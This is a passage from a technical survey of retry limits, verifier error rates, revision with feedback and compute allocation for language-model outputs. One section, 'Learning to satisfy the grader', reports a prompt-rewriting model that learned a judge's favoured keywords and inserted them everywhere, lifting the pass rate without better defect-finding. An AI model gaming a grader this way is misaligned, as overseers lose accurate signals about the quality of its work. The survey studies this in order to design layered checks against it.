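Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made the best-known measurement of this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They took each set's own unit tests as the verifier and used the much fuller test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether a program was really correct. In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned every number into an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

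Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. To test every retry limit from 1 to 200, Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each HumanEval task's 200 programs 1,000 times and each time returned the first program within the limit that passed the original tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and a task with no passing program scored 0. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points for returning a wrong program. Compute did not affect the score.

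The best limits were often below ten. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. If the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. A penalty of 0, the usual assumption in earlier work, was the only one at which more attempts never hurt.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. Their best retry limits were also much higher, especially when the penalty for accepting a wrong program was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. One possibility is that the Code Llama and Command models had more tasks with low but non-zero pass rates, which keep adding correct programs at later attempts.

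They also built a simple model of the process, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. The share of accepted programs that are correct is 84% at the first attempt, 58% at the second and 42% at the third. By the c/(1 + c) rule, the best limit is two attempts if the harm from accepting a wrong program equals the benefit from accepting a correct one, and one attempt if the harm is twice the benefit. When the harm was ten times the benefit, the best limit was zero for almost every model they examined.

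Their second main finding is that, in many of their comparisons, a weaker model with unlimited attempts was still less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt. This happens because resampling doesn't raise the share of accepted programs that are correct. If that share is 80% for the weak model, and the strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts.

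Tasks with poor tests caused most of this gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct. When tests are poor, writing better ones is likely to help more than allowing more attempts. Wrong programs that passed were also worse than correct ones in other ways, such as following instructions about variable names and comments less often.

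### Newer models and harder tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* appeared at ICLR in 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier. Frontier models now score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), so the paper's specific limits are a poor guide for current systems. However, the underlying effect has appeared in newer tests.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The verifier compared only the final answer with a reference answer. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from:

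| First accepted solution to the problem | Accepted solutions judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% |
| Attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| Attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

The first group included only problems on which one of the first two attempts passed and the other failed, so the easiest problems are missing and the true contrast is probably larger. Many of these solutions reached the right number by bad reasoning. That matters to Rao and colleagues because they study training data, but it may not matter to someone who needs only the number. The rates from two language-model judges also rose but were much lower, from 7% to 13% and from 12% to 24%, so a builder who labelled a replay with such a judge could set the limit too high.

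The risk of accepting a wrong output also depends on the generator. On HumanEval, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the original tests accept 1.5% of wrong programs by the old model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because weaker models write more wrong programs. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, and the tests accepted every correct program, 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs and 95% of GPT-4o's would be correct. On a task that neither can solve, however, the stronger model is much more likely to get a wrong program accepted. If the average rates of 31% and 1.5% applied to that task, the tests would accept a wrong program within five attempts 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 7% of the time for Vicuna.

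Tests for realistic software work also accept wrong solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, and its top score reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). That score counts any patch that passes the project's own tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches, and these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or 20%, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports. On 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the added tests had to be changed because they required details specific to one reference patch. If 80% of passing patches are correct, even a single attempt only breaks even when a wrong patch does four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

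A low measured false acceptance rate can also be misleading. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested automatic checks on agents' work by damaging the work in known ways. Once repaired, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged outputs, which puts the false acceptance rate below about 1.8%. The same checks accepted 23.3% of outputs damaged in new ways. Over five attempts at an impossible task, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 73% at the second rate, compared with at most 9% at the first.

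### When the generator writes the tests

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and assumed that these never reject a correct program. They did not address tests written by a language model, which are often necessary in practice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) partly addresses this case by having three models each write a program and its tests in a single call. The tests rejected 65% of correct programs by gpt-oss-20b, 49% of those by qwen3.6 and 13% of those by GPT-5.6-luna, because the models had stated the wrong expected outputs.

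In the 100-task example, halving the true acceptance rate from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the best limit at c = 1 from five to seven, since correct outputs need more chances to pass. But the net gain falls from 29 points to 17, and at c = 4 the best limit falls from one to zero. So besides using extra compute, false rejections keep solvable tasks in the loop for longer, while more wrong outputs are accepted on the impossible tasks.

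### Choosing the limit and threshold together

A higher retry limit makes a stricter threshold more attractive. With many attempts available, a verifier can miss some correct outputs as long as the ones it accepts are reliable, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out. Suppose the builder of the 100-task system could instead use a strict threshold with T = 0.2 and F = 0.01:

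| Threshold | Retry limit | Correct | Wrong | Total attempts | Net at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6, F = 0.05 | 1 | 18 | 3.5 | 100 | 4 |
| T = 0.6, F = 0.05 | 5 | 43 | 14 | 346 | −12 |
| T = 0.2, F = 0.01 | 8 | 32 | 5 | 650 | 12 |
| T = 0.2, F = 0.01 | 20 | 45 | 11 | 1,285 | 3 |

Allowing twenty attempts with the strict threshold gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than allowing five with the looser threshold, but uses nearly four times the compute. At c = 4, the strict threshold with a limit of eight triples the best net gain.

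Using a verifier to reject outputs can lower the success rate when very few attempts are allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that discarding every patch scoring below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because some of the rejected patches were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them. The paper's planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. It counted only correct patches, so it treated a wrong patch the same as no patch. If a wrong patch is worse than none, using the verifier could be right even for a single attempt.

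### Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces

Cheng, Dai and Sun (*Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, 2026) compared several retry limits. They trained models to answer questions about images and to add short claims that a program can check, such as the number of red objects. One check tests each claim against the image, and another tests whether it contradicts earlier claims. If a claim fails, the system deletes the failed step, returns to the last claim that passed, and adds a marker prompting the model to try another path. The model gets no information about the error, so this is close to resampling. The limit applies to the whole answer and doesn't count first attempts.

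These are the results for a model with 13 billion parameters on GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, and VCR, which asks about film scenes:

| Retries allowed | GQA accuracy | VCR accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% | 68.8% | 1.95 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 70.2% | 2.15 |
| 2 | 68.8% | 71.0% | 2.32 |
| 3 | 69.4% | 71.4% | 2.41 |
| 5 | 69.5% | 71.5% | 2.85 |
| 10 | 69.5% | 71.5% | 3.42 |

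The first retry brings more than half of the total gain. The gains level off at three retries, partly because only 2.1% of GQA questions and 4.7% of VCR questions ran out of retries at that limit. Raising the limit from three to ten added a full second, which is harder to explain, since seven more full-length attempts on 2.1% of questions would add only about 0.35 seconds on average.

Accuracy levels off here instead of falling because the system answers every question, so accepting a wrong answer scores no worse than running out of retries and guessing wrongly. These figures therefore can't show whether a system allowed to abstain would do better with a lower limit.

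When Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold for the image check from 0.85 to 0.95, GQA accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.8% and the time per question rose to 3.15 seconds. The false rejection rate doubled to about 11%, so the system used more of its three retries on steps that were already right.

### When the attempts run out

With a limit of five, 43 of the 100 tasks in the example end without an accepted answer. The builder has to decide what the system does with them:

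| Policy | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 43 | 14 | 43 |
| Return the last attempt | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Return a new, unchecked attempt | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| Return the best rejected attempt, with perfect ranking | 47 | 53 | 0 |

When retries run out, returning the last attempt is the worst way to answer, because the verifier has just rejected it. On a solvable task, a rejected attempt is right 39% of the time, while a new attempt is right 60% of the time. But even with perfect ranking, returning the best rejected attempt adds 39 wrong answers and only 4 correct ones, because most of the remaining tasks are impossible.

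Chow's rule, a classic result that *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) applies to language models, is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from abstaining. With the scoring used here, the system should answer only if the answer's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That chance is at most about 10% for the best rejected attempts, so the system should return them only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at most about a tenth of the reward for a correct one. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the same idea while the model is still writing, so the model abstains as soon as the estimated value of continuing falls below the value of abstaining.

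Returning the best attempt suits work that is useful even when imperfect. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, built a system that tries to reproduce an article's published statistics from its text and data. GPT-5.2 writes and runs the analysis, then scores the match with the published result from 0 to 100. The system accepts a score of at least 95 and otherwise tries again, up to 100 times, using feedback from earlier attempts. It then returns the highest-scoring attempt and reports the remaining differences for a person to review.

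They tested it on three tables and a figure from a 1996 sociology article about musical dislikes:

| Target | Attempts | Average score | Best score | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 100 | 39.6 | 74 | 18th |
| Table 2 | 100 | 23.6 | 63 | 78th |
| Table 3 | 100 | 68.7 | 85 | 58th |
| Figure 1 | 24 | 64.5 | 95 | 24th |

Only the figure reached the threshold. Returning the last attempt at each table would have discarded a better earlier one, and the final 82 attempts at Table 1 brought no improvement. The best attempt at Table 1 was still informative. It estimated the effect of education in the simplest model at −0.332, compared with −0.322 in the article, but used 758 respondents instead of 787.

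The highest of 100 scores from a language model is probably somewhat too high, so the difference reports matter more than the score. The generator can also see the results it is trying to match. Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that it can match them by trial and error, using a method that differs from the article's. They consider even this useful because it reveals where the article's description is incomplete, but it is not evidence that the system has recovered the original analysis.

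**Returning the last attempt.** Spring AI's example code does this after 16 failures. The danger is that a retry can break a correct answer as well as repair a wrong one. Suppose a detector flags N answers, of which a share π are really wrong. If a retry repairs a share R of the wrong answers and breaks a share D of the correct ones, replacing every flagged answer changes the number of correct answers by

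N × (πR − (1 − π)D).

In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), this policy gained 8 correct answers on 1,319 questions. Keeping both answers and using further evidence to choose between them gained 15, but neither gain was statistically significant.

**Returning an unchecked answer with a flag.** When Cheng and colleagues' system runs out of retries, it first looks for an answer in the reasoning that passed its checks. If there is none, it runs the original model without checks and marks the result as less reliable. That model answers 56.7% of all GQA questions correctly when it reasons in steps, and probably a smaller share of the questions that reach this point. A flag helps only if the user or the next program acts on it, so it should also give the reason. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) requires coding agents that can't fully test their work to hand over a patch, mark it as unverified and report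 what blocked the verification.

**Asking a person.** This is the most expensive policy per task, but a person can correct faults in the verifier. When a task uses up every attempt, the generator may be unable to solve it, or the verifier may be rejecting correct work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require more than the issue specifies. Among the flagged tasks that none of 30 leading systems had solved, 545 of 745 patches (73%) passed once the excessive requirements were relaxed, compared with none of 30 patches to unflagged tasks. No retry limit would have got those 545 patches accepted, so a person who receives an unanswered task should check why the verifier rejected the attempts before trying to solve it.

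## Retrying with the verifier's feedback

Revision makes each attempt depend on the one before it, unlike resampling. Good feedback lets the generator fix an error and keep the rest of its work. But revision can make a correct answer wrong, or carry one wrong idea through every later attempt.

### A two-state model

Suppose every answer is either correct or wrong. In each round, revision repairs a wrong answer with probability r and breaks a correct one with probability b. If a share a of the answers is correct before the round, the share afterwards is

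a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r.

Accuracy stops changing when revision repairs as many answers as it breaks, so that (1 − a)r = ab. Solving for a gives

long-run accuracy = r / (r + b).

Each round multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and r/(r + b) by 1 − r − b. In the long run, accuracy approaches r/(r + b) wherever it starts, so revision lowers accuracy if the generator starts above that value. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same result in different notation.

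In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for 29 open models that reconsidered their answers without any new information. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B first got 230 of 1,319 problems right. One round of revision repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers (r = 35.0%) and broke 44 of the 230 correct ones (b = 19.1%), raising accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. Zhang ran only that round. If both rates stayed the same, accuracy would reach 55% after a second round and 60% after a third, and would approach 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191), or 65%, in the long run.

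The same calculation gives very different results for other models (BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions):

| Model and task | Accuracy before | r | b | After one round | Predicted long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |

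The two Llama models repair the same share of their errors, and the larger one breaks far fewer correct answers. Revision still lowers the larger model's accuracy because most of its answers are already correct. A generator that is right 95% of the time and repairs 35% of its errors gains from revision only if it breaks fewer than 1.8% of its correct answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. In a separate test on BoolQ, a neutral request to reconsider did the least damage, and forceful instructions to switch answers broke more answers than they repaired.

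Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for eight models on a range of tasks, again without outside feedback. But r can fall from round to round if some errors are harder to repair than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers can't be repaired, and each round repairs 70% of the other wrong answers. The first round repairs 35% of all the errors, but the second repairs only 16% of those that remain, so the long-run formula overestimates accuracy.

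### When a verifier decides what to revise

In an accept-or-retry loop, the generator revises only the outputs that the verifier rejects, which leaves most correct answers unchanged. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and every problem has Llama-3.1-8B's rates from the table. Resampling until the verifier accepts an output gives 72% accuracy. Revising until it accepts one gives 88%, because a retry after a wrong answer succeeds 35% of the time instead of 17%.

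Revision can raise the quality of the outputs that reach the verifier, so the accuracy ceiling for resampling doesn't apply to it. This advantage depends on two conditions that often aren't met: the generator has to repair errors more often than it would avoid them in a fresh attempt, and the verifier has to judge revised outputs as accurately as first attempts.

### Repeating the mistake in view

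In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how a failed attempt affects the next one. They gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Most of the open models scored roughly 10 to 20 points lower on competition mathematics than when they solved the problems from scratch. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 78% to 42% when it was shown one wrong solution. The strongest commercial models lost much less. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.75% on ten problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with or without a wrong solution.

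After the models were told that a solution was wrong, their new Game of 24 solutions were still closer to it in structure than fresh solutions were. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own work, while majority voting over independent solutions became more accurate.

Studies of revision often compare it with making no retry at all, which credits the feedback with whatever a second attempt would have achieved anyway. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects. Small Qwen coding models made up to eight retries on each of 378 Python tasks, with four different retry prompts:

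| What the retry prompt contains | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, retrying with the test output appears to add 12 points over not retrying, but the result is 6 points lower than with fresh attempts. When the failed program was in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries produced almost the same program again, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

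The differences for the largest model are too small to be reliable. Verma also found that the penalty shrinks as first attempts improve. Showing the failed program to a DeepSeek model that solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt lowered its performance by 13.8 points, but the drop was only 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 71%. A likely reason is that a better generator's failed programs are usually closer to correct. These penalties therefore probably overstate the problem for current frontier models.

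### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

In the two-state model, accuracy should approach 100% if revision never makes a correct answer wrong and r stays constant. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the risk of losing correct answers by using a program to compare each answer with the known solution and keep those that were right. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error. It was given the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The generator then tried again with all its earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

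One study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of questions. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, and the gap was 3% to 8% on GPQA. Claude became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, with or without extended thinking, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy when it had to multiply ordinary numbers using the rules of base 16.

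Detailed feedback helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong, letting Llama 4 Maverick solve eight more of the 30 AIME problems. But models often failed to use even the simplest information. On multiple-choice questions, they kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out, although they could have found the right answer by elimination.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to the generator failing to use feedback that was clear and accurate, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human labels matched 96% of the classifications in a sample. Raising the temperature each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.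 The models' confidence and their familiarity with the subject did not explain the failures. Different models got stuck on different questions, so sending a stuck problem to another generator may work better than an eleventh round of feedback, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

This test favours revision because the check never accepts a wrong answer or sends back a correct one, and the model writing the feedback has the correct answer. An ordinary verifier makes both kinds of error and has to find faults without the answer. The plateaus are therefore probably higher than the same generators would reach with ordinary feedback. They are not a limit for newer models, since the generators date from 2025 or earlier.

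### Seven revisions guided by a judge

In Kim's table-recognition study, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged its own HTML without a reference answer, giving a score out of 100 and a list of errors. It then revised the HTML using the table image, its previous HTML and the error list. It did this seven times for every table, whatever the score. Kim measured true quality with TEDS, which scores how closely an HTML table's structure and contents match a reference version, from 0 to 1.

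| | FinTabNet (476 financial tables) | OmniDocBench (272 tables from varied documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in true quality | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Outputs the judge scored 95 or higher | 80% | 79% |

On FinTabNet, true quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and 44% of the loss came with the first revision. The judge's scores were of little use for detecting the drop, because most stayed near the top of the scale. When the score and true quality both changed between rounds, they moved in the same direction 65% of the time on FinTabNet and 45% on OmniDocBench. Stopping at the first output with no listed errors, which is close to an ordinary accept-or-retry loop, would still have lowered true quality by 0.016 on FinTabNet.

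On 99 of the tables, a general instruction to improve the HTML lowered quality by 0.012, the same amount as the judge's comments did, so bad comments do not seem to explain the drop. The comments mainly led the generator to make more changes. It left the output unchanged in 54% of rounds with the comments and 84% without them. In one example, the first output correctly placed a section label in an ordinary cell. The judge's feedback was that this obscured the hierarchy, and the generator turned the label into a header across the whole table, which did not match the reference.

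Kim then told the generator to keep the previous HTML unless the picture clearly showed an error. Without judge comments, 4 FinTabNet tables lost more than 0.10 with this instruction, down from 17, but average quality did not improve. In a smaller test that included the comments, the instruction did not reliably prevent damage.

The change in quality depended on the starting quality, as the two-state model would suggest. In a check on 100 tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 0.57 and gained 0.09, while Kimi K2.6 started at 0.86 and lost 0.06.

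Kim concludes that a judge can be useful for evaluation but too unreliable to guide revision. Kim finds that keeping the first output was the safest policy tested, and recommends a program that detects changes in a table's structure. The size of the average loss is less certain, because the 0.012 loss did not recur in two later runs. Some of the measured damage also reflects the reference's formatting conventions, which a reader might not care about.

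Other systems limit what a revision can change. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, Park (2025) found that rewriting a whole response often broke requirements it had already met, so the system edits only the parts the feedback mentions. In *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), one agent reviews telescope proposals and another revises them. When the reviewer did not quote the passage it was criticising, the reviser often changed unrelated text, including text that was correct. Requiring the reviewer to quote the passage made the revisions more precise.

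### Learning to satisfy the grader

Feedback gives the generator information about the verifier as well as the task, and the generator can use it to pass more often without doing the task better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this problem in systems that automatically rewrite other models' prompts. In one of them, a judge checked whether the explanations for flagged contract clauses matched a human reviewer's reasoning. The model that rewrote the prompts found that the judge favoured certain keywords and added them to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects.

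Wahi sees the same danger in ordinary retry loops. In the system the paper describes, the writer can make up to three attempts at a rejected prompt change and keeps every earlier objection. A change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at getting the judge's approval. Wahi did not measure how often this happens.

In the example with the 60% and 5% acceptance rates, the accuracy of revision falls from 88% to 81% if the false acceptance rate for revised outputs rises from 5% to 10%. If it rises to 20%, accuracy falls to 71%, slightly below the 72% from resampling. A builder should therefore measure the false acceptance rate separately for revised outputs, and run the final check with a verifier that did not write the feedback.

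Wahi's main defence is a fixed order of checks:

1. Mechanical tests run first. They limit the number of edits and added examples, look for forbidden instructions, and confirm that the new prompt still has the required format.
2. The judge sees only changes that pass these tests, and its approval can't override a mechanical rejection.
3. The system applies the change, runs the full set of evaluation cases, and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

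A revised change goes back to the first step, the mechanical tests, because fixing a problem the judge found can break a mechanical rule. Running these tests first also saves compute, since they use almost none, while a judge's review takes about 10,000 tokens. A full run on the largest set of cases took about 45 million tokens.

These checks stopped or reversed 13 of about 50 rounds of prompt changes. Six of the 13 had passed the mechanical tests and the judge but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Some rejections resulted from a conflict within the system, whose instructions allowed three added examples while its mechanical test allowed only one. The evidence comes from one company's systems, with a single model family and between 9 and 100 cases in each set, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often.

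An accept-or-retry loop can use the same order. Code should compile and pass its tests before a judge reviews its design, and a summary should meet its length limit before a judge reviews its contents.

### An objection no revision can meet

A judge can also reject every attempt for a reason the generator can't fix. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching a set of passages. In one version, a judge had to approve the agent's plan before the agent could start. The judge rejected the plans for all five questions, repeatedly objecting that a plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plans did not help.

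After the last rejection, the system tried the question without a plan. Across all versions of the agent with checks, 12 of 15 runs without a plan gave the right answer, compared with only 1 of 12 runs with one. The pilot consisted of 47 runs on the same five questions, with one 8-billion-parameter model serving as both agent and judge. It shows that this failure can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

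If the judge repeats an objection after the generator has tried to address it, the loop should stop revising and pass the output to a different verifier or a person. Afoud and Wu also suggest turning a judge's recurring valid objections into code. Their judge once caught an answer that was only placeholder text, and three lines of code caught such answers from then on.

### When to stop revising

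A builder needs a rule for when to stop revising an output that stays below the threshold:

| Rule | What it handles well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed number of rounds | Limits cost and time | Cuts off some outputs that are still improving and wastes rounds on others |
| Stop when the score stops rising | Detects revisions that bring no measured gain | Can stop too early if scores are noisy or often tied |
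| Stop when the text stops changing | Detects near-copies without another judgment | Can't tell a finished answer from a persistent error |
| Stop when neither changes | One misleading signal can't end the loop | Can run longer, so it still needs a cap |

AstroReview uses the last rule. It stops after three rounds, or earlier if two successive drafts have a text similarity above 0.90 and their scores differ by less than one point. Wang and colleagues require both signals because either can occur by chance. The writer sometimes makes only superficial edits in response to serious criticism, and the reviewer sometimes gives two different drafts the same score.

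The acceptance rate reportedly rose by 66% after two rounds of revision. But the same model wrote and reviewed the proposals, so part of the gain could come from revisions that satisfied the reviewer without improving the proposals.

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that a model's changes to its own text shrink quickly from round to round, but a text that has stopped changing isn't necessarily right. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) therefore measures quality as well as change. In an accept-or-retry loop, an output that stops changing while its score is still below the threshold should count as a failure, just as if it had used up its attempts.

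A low retry limit is a sensible starting point, since most gains come early. In Verma's experiment, about half of the total gain came within the first two retries, and almost none came after the seventh. More elaborate controllers, such as the one in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), compare the expected gain from each further round with its cost.

### When to start afresh

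After a rejection, the better retry is the one more likely to produce a correct output. Let w be the share of rejected outputs that were actually correct, and p the chance that a fresh attempt at one of these rejected tasks is right. Revision is better if

w(1 − b) + (1 − w)r > p.

With Llama-3.1-8B's rates and a verifier that accepts 60% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, 8% of rejected outputs are correct. A revision is then correct 39% of the time, compared with 17% for a fresh attempt. False rejections favour revision because a generator is usually more likely to keep a correct answer when revising than to produce one again from scratch. In real systems, p, the chance that a fresh attempt is correct, is usually lower than the average pass rate because rejected tasks tend to be harder.

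Recent results suggest that whether revision or a fresh attempt works better often depends on the type of feedback. In *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark where agents design algorithms that split up large optimisation problems, 119 first attempts failed. One revision succeeded in 94 of these cases, and one fresh attempt succeeded in 67. Revision had the largest advantage when the feedback showed that the agent had used the wrong method. The advantage mostly disappeared for GPT-6 Luna, which usually failed by missing the numerical target and received no feedback beyond that fact. Within three attempts, Luna solved 75 of 81 problems with revision and 76 without it. Fresh attempts also nearly caught up across all models. After ten attempts, the totals were 970 out of 972 with revision and 963 without it.

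Even when the verifier is an exact test, revising a failed attempt may not work better than retrying without it. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), the stronger of two models retried 85 failed repairs of real Python bugs. Showing it the previous attempt raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 19 points.

A fresh start is usually better when:

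- the feedback says only that the output is wrong
- the whole approach is mistaken, so local edits can't fix it
- successive revisions are nearly identical
- the generator is weak and its first attempts are rarely close to correct.

Revision suits long outputs that are mostly right and have a specific fault. A builder can test this by taking a few hundred rejected outputs, making one revision and one fresh attempt for each, and labelling the results without relying on the verifier that wrote the feedback. The comparison should also count tokens, because in Verma's test, asking the model to diagnose its failed program before rewriting it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as starting again.

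## Dividing a fixed compute budget

When many tasks share one compute budget, each extra attempt at one task leaves fewer attempts for the others, so a builder has to decide how to divide attempts among tasks. Within each task, the builder also chooses whether to use the next unit of compute for a new attempt, more work on the current one, or another check.

### The value of one more attempt

Another attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed and this one succeeds. For a task with pass rate p, after k independent attempts, the next one therefore raises the chance of solving the task by

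p(1 − p)^k.

Suppose a system must fix in advance how to share six attempts among three tasks with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02. These are the values of successive attempts, with the six largest in bold:

| Pass rate | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.900** | **0.090** | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | **0.300** | **0.210** | **0.147** | **0.103** | 0.072 |
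| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The values fall along each row, so the best plan is to take the six largest, which means two attempts at the easy task, four at the middle one and none at the hard one. This solves 1.75 tasks on average. Two attempts at each task would solve 1.54, and one attempt at the easy task, two at the middle one and three at the hard one would solve 1.47.

A larger budget reverses the order, so the hardest task gets the most attempts. With 100 attempts, the best split is 3, 13 and 84, because more attempts at the two easier tasks would add almost nothing.

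The best number of attempts for a task with pass rate p is close to ln(r/λ)/r, where r = −ln(1 − p) and λ is a cut-off that falls as the budget grows. Tasks with r below λ get no attempts, and tasks with r = eλ (e ≈ 2.72) get the most. In the six-attempt example, λ is about 0.07, so a task with a pass rate below 7% would get no attempts and one with a pass rate of about 17% would get the most.

### Giving harder tasks more attempts

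Some published methods give the hardest tasks the most attempts. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae found at least 13 such methods among 221 papers on dividing compute between tasks, though automated screening may have missed others. Bae then measured how much of the possible gain these methods achieve.

The study replayed stored attempts instead of running models. Public collections hold up to 10,000 attempts per problem, enough to estimate each pass rate closely and calculate how many problems any allocation would solve. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem, with at least one for every problem. The allocation rules used the true pass rates, which a real system wouldn't have. One rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. Another splits the problems by difficulty into three equal groups and divides the attempts among them in the ratio 21:30:45, with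 the most going to the hardest group.

The possible gain in this table is the improvement of the best allocation over equal shares. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems:

| Problems and generator | Average pass rate | Possible gain | Captured by the 95% rule | Captured by three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% | −34% |
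| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 32% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 28% |

The 95% rule fails on hard problems because it divides the budget almost equally. A problem with a 1% pass rate needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of success, so with 16 attempts per problem, nearly every problem reaches the cap. The three-group rule does worse than equal shares because it moves attempts to problems that are too hard to solve at this budget.

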